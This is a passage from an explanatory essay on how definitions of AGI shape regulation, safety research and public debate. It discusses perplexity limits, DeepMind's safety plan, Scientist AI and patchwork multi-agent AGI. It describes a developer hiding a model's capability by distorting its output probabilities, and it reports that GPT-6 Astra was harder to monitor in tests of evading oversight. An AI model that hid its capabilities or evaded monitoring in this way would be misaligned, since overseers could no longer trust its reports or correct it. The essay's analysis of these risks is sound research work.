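California's law makes these private triggers partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework explaining the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. Because each company still sets its own thresholds, a cautious company may take on more legal duties than a careless one.

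Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments also choose concrete, observable triggers. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks and substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They intend these as signs that planners should revise their forecasts, not as conditions for legal duties. A law would need more detail. If AI did 90 of a laboratory's 100 tasks but people spent most of their working hours on the other ten, lawyers could argue about whether AI had automated 90% of the research or much less.

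### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

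Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a language model. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities *p₁, p₂, …, pₙ*, the perplexity is

*(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*.

Suppose a passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no model could go below without new safeguards.

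As a trigger, perplexity has a clear advantage over computing. If developers find a way to train equally good predictors with less computing, the models will fall below a computing threshold, but their perplexity will still show how well they predict. Perplexity can also be calculated for any model that predicts text, without deciding whether the model counts as AGI.

The companies would have to agree on how to measure perplexity and which text to use. If a different model split the same three-word passage into six pieces and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the passage no better. The companies could avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty per letter. They would also need text that no model had seen in training, because a model that had memorised the text would predict it perfectly.

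Like other capability measures, perplexity can't show whether a model is good at making weapons in particular, whether it can work alone for a week, or what it will try to do. The safeguards required at each step would have to cover all three. Systems B and C might predict text too poorly to come near any limit.

The SAFE AI Act leaves the choice of measure more open. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the government's AI standards centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop a model. Regulators could change the measure if it stopped working, but companies would find it harder to predict what the law would require.

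The measure would also be easy to game. Suppose a model gives one word a 90% chance of coming next and another word 10%, and those odds are correct. Its perplexity will be about 1.38. If its developer adds a step that changes 90% to 70% and 10% to 30%, the perplexity rises to about 1.55 and the model looks weaker, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the original predictions. Inspectors with full access might discover this, but a company reporting its own results could hide it.

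Even an honest company might respond to the perplexity limit by using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. This can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable, perhaps by training them to work alone for longer, and the trigger would not detect the change.

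## How the definition steers safety research

A legal trigger matters only once somebody has built a system that might meet it, but safety researchers have to choose what to work on years earlier. A researcher who pictures AGI as an expert in everything will worry about how people could check its work, while one who pictures an agent pursuing goals may look for ways to build capable AI without goals.

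### Preparing for a system better than its supervisors

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a capability definition of AGI. It plans for Exceptional AGI, meaning systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues chose this level as an illustration. They don't think any one level marks where the danger begins, because different severe harms require different capabilities.

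The choice still affects their research. Few people could reliably check the work of a system this good, so much of the plan concerns "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy slipped in a subtle mistake, the other would ideally find and explain it. For Competent AGI, which only has to match the median skilled adult, human experts could check much more of the work without AI help.

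Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about how AGI will develop:

- Companies will keep using current methods, which train large models on ever more data and computing power.
- Progress won't stop at human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful systems will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would then speed up AI.
- Capabilities won't jump suddenly if computing and research effort grow gradually.

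The last assumption lets them test safety methods on existing models and postpone work on superintelligence and on "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while running that its aims change. In 2025 they thought models were still too poor at learning on the spot for goal drift to be a pressing danger, and they cited ARC-AGI as a test of this skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done well on a later version, ARC-AGI-3. This weakens one reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that the model's goals drift.

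The plan also concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. It leaves out harm that an AI causes by mistake, which Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering to keep rare. It also leaves out structural risks, where harm comes from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and no single one is at fault.

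Research aimed at a very capable general system can miss narrow dangers. A better way to supervise Exceptional AGI would do nothing about System B, the small program that breaks into hospital computers, especially if a criminal gang had built it. DeepMind does test its own models for hacking, but it does so because of its work on misuse and would have the same reason if it had never defined AGI.

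### A capable system without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers have pursued intelligence and agency together because humans have both. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The Scientist AI would be a lot like System A, the expert question-answerer. They hope it could help scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help researchers build smarter AI safely.

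LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. It wants to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances.

A successful Scientist AI could count as AGI under the capability definition but not under the autonomy definition. Perhaps surprisingly, its designers don't use the autonomy definition. Bengio and colleagues apply "AGI" to AI with intelligence comparable to a human's, but also write of "agentic AGIs", a phrase that would be redundant if every AGI were an agent. Bengio also co-authored the definition based on ten mental abilities. His programme grew out of a theory about what makes AI dangerous, and that theory is easier to state if autonomy is separate from AGI.

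*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, called the Predictor. Its task is to estimate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from initial estimates and updating them correctly on all the evidence.

The first step is to rewrite the training text. For example, "The bridge is safe" becomes "an engineer wrote in 2019 that the bridge is safe". The Predictor then has to infer whether the bridge is safe, as one possible explanation of why the engineer wrote that, instead of learning to repeat what engineers say. The second step is to train the Predictor without ever rewarding it for what happens after it answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence events. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

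Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Group all possible Predictors by how much error they make in training. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

*P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R*.

If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in 1,000. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small, mainly because severe harm would require many coordinated false answers that training would not reward. They also list what the rewriting step has to achieve but don't give a complete method.

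In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources for training and testing the project's main components (LawZero, 2026). That September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which would help pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada (Riehl, 2026). The case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical, because LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products only in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

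Other researchers want to measure agency instead of removing it. The 2025 paper *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* argues that the usual tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence, because they score reasoning, choice of tools and completed tasks together. It calls for ways to quantify and control agency separately. Genewein and colleagues mention a third approach, "myopic" AI, which would pursue only immediate or short-term rewards.

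### Obedient systems in the wrong hands

A system with no goals of its own can still help people pursue theirs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its safety argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The guardrail might block a poisoner's request, but someone who controlled the software could presumably remove the guardrail.

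*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection to AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. A good oracle would be a powerful resource for whoever had access to it. If it is supposed to help defenders more than attackers, its designers must already have made some progress in giving it the right values, which is part of the problem they hoped to avoid.

Making agents more obedient can have the same drawback. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AGI aligned with people's goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Other things being equal, an agent that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow harmful ones more faithfully. They think that researchers could in principle align AI without making misuse easier,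 but that good governance would still be essential.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI" to mean generally intelligent *agents* and still discuss misuse, so including autonomy in the definition doesn't stop researchers from noticing it. But their definition excludes System A, which a poisoner could misuse even if it never acted on its own.

### Testing for the dangers on a list

Hazard research starts from a particular harm and works backwards. In the method Shah and colleagues describe, researchers first build a threat model, which is a realistic account of who might cause severe harm with AI, how they would do it and how much damage they would do. They then decide which capabilities the attacker would need from the AI and write tasks to test for them.

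Suppose the threat is an attack on a power grid. An attacker might have to get into the company's network, reach the computers that control the grid, and shut down equipment without being stopped. Testers could build a replica of these systems and set a model each of these tasks. If the model failed badly, its developer could argue that it couldn't help much with this attack. If it did well, the developer would add protections, such as monitoring and tighter access, and ask a separate team to try to defeat them. Real attackers may try harder than testers, so Shah and colleagues would give that team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections.

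This research suits a hazard definition of AGI but doesn't depend on one. DeepMind does it while using a capability definition, and other companies' safety policies rely on similar tests.

These tests can identify System B as dangerous even though it is narrow, but they can't find a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Shah and colleagues expect their approach to work for future capabilities as long as threat modelling identifies them before they cause severe harm. They admit that their plan doesn't fully cover AI scientists inventing new technologies that favour attackers, which is another reason to keep measuring general capability as well.

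### AGI made of many systems

All three definitions describe a property of a single system, *x*, and most safety methods also deal with a single system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI might first arise as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI on its own. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

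They think economics favours this arrangement. The most capable models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will often choose cheaper specialised models, and shared communication standards make it easier for those models to work together.

Such a network could become AGI abruptly, as measured by *G(x)*, the share of cognitive tasks on which a system meets the standard. Suppose ten specialists each handle a different 10% of the tasks, so each has a *G* of 0.1. If the software that assigns the tasks picks the right specialist 80% of the time, the network has a *G* of about 0.8. An update that raises the software's accuracy to 95% would take the network past a threshold of 0.9 without any specialist improving.

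Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise such a change at once. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many subjects that no single member could solve, and for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. To limit the danger, they would keep agents in controlled markets without direct access to the open internet, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. Economic pressure to reduce human oversight would make these measures hard to sustain.

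Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, so they were not a patchwork of specialists, but tests of a single agent would still have missed what they could do together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Neither DeepMind's 2025 plan nor the argument for Scientist AI closes this gap, because the plan sets structural risks aside and Bengio and colleagues prove their result only for a single Predictor.

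We could let *x* stand for a network in any of the three definitions, but we would then have to decide which agents belong to it. Agents may join for one task and leave after a minute, and some members may be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that included people hired for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the agents set the objectives. Adding autonomy or hazard to the definition wouldn't settle which agents and people belong to the network.

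### How the wording moves forecasts

Researchers also choose projects based on how much time they think they have, and their estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in January 2024. The median date for a 50% chance of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but for the full automation of all occupations it was 2116.

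Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for jobs partly to the time it takes to adopt technology. But the survey question was about when occupations would become fully automat*able*, and respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. So much of the gap between the two dates probably comes from the wording.

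These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Sarma and colleagues also report more recent figures from Metaculus, a website where people make and combine forecasts.

| What people forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
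| AGI by Metaculus's criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |

All three dates moved closer, so the trend doesn't depend on one definition. But we can't attribute the whole difference between 2047 and 2033 to forecasters changing their minds, because Metaculus used criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI and drew on different forecasters.

The differences are large enough to change which research looks worthwhile. A 15-year project that began in 2024 would finish in 2039, eight years before the survey's date for AI doing every task but six years after the Metaculus date. Shah and colleagues, who think powerful AI by 2030 is plausible, chose methods that developers can quickly add to current training. They think slower work, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, is worth funding, but they leave it out of their main plan.

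### Definitions, money and methods

DeepMind's plan is the clearest documented case of a definition affecting research, because Shah and colleagues link their choice of Exceptional AGI to what they cover and what they postpone. The definition was only one influence, since they also favoured methods that already had experimental support and that a company could use soon.

In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and with how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues' brief account doesn't separate the two effects. Aguilera Briones asserts that whoever sets the definition "reorders public research priorities", but does not measure the effect. The claim is plausible, since a funder could reject a proposal about narrow hacking tools as irrelevant to AGI.

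Funding influences safety research more obviously than the definition does. The commitment of up to C$300 million will pay for research on AI without goals whether or not anyone changes the definition of AGI. The funders have other aims too. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

To measure a definition's influence, researchers could compare the projects a funder supported before and after it changed its definition of AGI, if its budget stayed the same. Comparing these changes with those at a similar funder that kept its old definition would help show how much came from new methods or new fears about AI.

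## How the definition affects public discussion

Most people hear about AGI from companies, which often announce it without defining it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI and added, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

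Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The post had more than 10 million views by the next morning, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had made a similar claim in March, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). His test then was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he didn't mention this test in September.

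Reports differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The AGI Society found none in his statement. The Next Web wrote that he had used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it said was systems generally smarter than humans. But the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", and the wording about being smarter than humans comes from another OpenAI page. System A, the expert question-answerer, could meet one of these definitions and fail the other, so anyone trying to work out what Brockman meant could easily have chosen the wrong definition.

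Brockman himself thinks "AGI" has no agreed meaning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called it "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise. He now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. His account fairly describes how people use the word, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove.

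Huang also had a financial interest, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre. His claim could still be true, but a definition would have let readers check it without trusting him.

### What the AGI Society could check

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests researchers proposed over the past 76 years. The tests included Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation; the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for.

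Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of computer use. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and it found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers had proposed. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. A more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and checked the proof.

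The comparison could show how Astra had done on particular tests, but not whether it was AGI, because researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Even ARC Prize, on whose ARC-AGI-3 test Astra got one of its best results, declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the test's levels, but ARC Prize pointed out that the test consists of closed puzzles with fixed rules, which are much simpler than the real world.

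The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. A set of tests, such as the ten-ability score, is still possible, but people would have to agree on the set before a company announced that its model had passed.

### An achievement, an actor or a warning

Under the capability definition, "AGI has arrived" is news of an achievement, like a computer beating the world chess champion in 1997. Readers would want to know which tasks Astra can do and how well people do the same tasks. Its test scores are relevant but incomplete evidence.

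Under the autonomy definition, the same sentence means that a new kind of actor exists. People would need to know what it can do unattended and who is responsible for its mistakes. A launch video showed Astra tidying the layout of a contract and making a 3D game while looking for food and reserving a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This shows some ability to work alone, but a company's own demonstration can't establish how often such jobs go wrong.

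Under the hazard definition, the sentence is a warning, and OpenAI had given one. Astra was the first of its models that it rated "critical" for hacking, because Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities in the released versions. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

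The public therefore heard about the achievement and the danger in the same week, but in different terms. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Both men could be right if Huang was using "AGI" to describe capability. But a reader who thought "AGI" meant a machine capable of catastrophe would have thought Huang was congratulating a customer on building such a machine.

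On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many other things to be a good guide. He prefers real interest rates (rates after inflation), which he expects to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that people anticipate. Astra's release barely affected real rates. Investors apparently didn't expect an economic transformation, but we can't tell whether they thought Huang was wrong or took "AGI" to mean something more modest.

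### War games with an undefined AGI

The closest evidence on how definitions affect decisions comes from war games at the research organisation RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants had to recommend a plan to the US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI.

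The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also saw that they would have to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

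These results suggest that definitions matter, but RAND did not assign the definitions at random. People brought their own, and someone who already feared China's progress might prefer a definition that made AGI seem close. Some of the disagreement wasn't about definitions. Two people can agree on what AGI is and still disagree about what the first country to build it would gain. The summary by Predd and colleagues is also more cautious than Sarma and colleagues' later account of the same exercises.

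Officials can discuss the dangers without settling the definition. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting of security experts and policymakers, including two members of Congress. The participants regarded the concept of AGI as contested, but they broadly agreed that more capable, general and autonomous systems could threaten national security, and that these risks don't depend on reaching a single milestone.

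### What a label can do

Randomised experiments show that people judge a machine differently depending on what it is called. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two of them. In the first, each of 397 people answered questions about one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". In the second, 622 people read about a decision-maker that either assigned a worker maintenance jobs in a factory or rated his calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers varied only what they called the decision-maker, using six of the terms for machines and, for comparison, "a manager".

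The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. But the participants knew almost nothing else about these systems, so the label probably influenced them more than it would influence someone who used Astra every day. Langer and colleagues also excluded people who forgot the term or failed another attention check, which removed 100 of the 722 participants in the second study. Someone glancing at a headline may pay less attention than those who remained, and so be less affected by its wording.

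In more recent experiments, published in 2024, Mesut Cicek and colleagues found that people were less willing to buy a product, such as a television, when its description included the words "artificial intelligence". The effect was stronger for riskier purchases. A label that attracts investors can therefore put off customers. Neither group of researchers tested the term "AGI".

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

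In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

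The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a capability definition with a very high threshold. It lists the dangers, including human extinction, in a separate sentence, so the signatories could give a strong warning without making danger part of the definition. This separation also made their demand for a ban coherent, because if superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, nobody could ever meet the condition for lifting the ban.

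The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults that month. In it, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it was proven safe and controllable or permanently. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which also supports stricter rules, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI.

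These polls are good evidence that many Americans are wary of machines far more capable than people. They are weaker evidence about how a definition affects opinion, because neither poll compared different definitions of the same term. Asking whether developers should wait for proof of safety also reminds people that the technology might be unsafe, even if the question defines it neutrally.

### Fear and advertising

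Defining AGI partly by its dangers could frighten people, but it could also make a product sound more impressive, since a machine that might overpower humanity must be very capable. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. But a danger can be real even if publicizing it helps the company. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, it also publicized how capable the model was, and Epoch AI's review found that some of the improvement was real.

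Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common worry that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved about 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. A hazard definition might therefore alarm people without distracting them, although reading a few headlines is a much weaker influence than hearing a frightening definition for years. The experiments also don't show how legislators would divide their limited time between catastrophe and present harms.

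A capability definition, by contrast, can become advertising. A government might set a threshold to show when a model needs more scrutiny, and a company might then advertise that its model has reached it. The word "frontier" is already used as a compliment. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the vagueness of "AGI" benefits the companies that sell it. Brockman's announcement supports their argument, because he welcomed people to the AGI era but left them to decide what that meant. An exact definition would make such claims riskier for companies, because a model could clearly fail to meet it.

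A precise definition doesn't help much if it is too easy to meet. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, has warned that companies promising AGI soon are usually using an easier definition. He thinks this makes people overestimate AI and could inflate an investment bubble. When AI disappointed people in earlier decades, funding collapsed in what researchers call "AI winters".

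Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* shows how little a definition of AGI can require. The consultancy describes its first stage of AGI as working effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and concludes that this stage has begun. Such a system could be useful, but the description leaves out both generality and autonomy.

Ng proposed a harder test, in which a judge designs several days of work on a computer and the AI has to do it as well as a skilled professional. Neither the AI nor the professional sees the tasks in advance, so developers can't train a model specifically for them. The result would still depend on which tasks the judge chose, since a model that passed as a call-centre worker might fail as an accountant.

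No published experiment has directly compared how people react to the capability, autonomy and hazard definitions of AGI, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could give everyone the same article about a new model, with one of the three definitions or none added at random. They could then ask how worried people were, whether they wanted to use the model and whether the law should require outside testing. If 50% supported testing under one definition and 60% under another, about 390 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also ask everyone afterwards what "AGI" means, because some people may ignore the definition and answer based on films they have seen.
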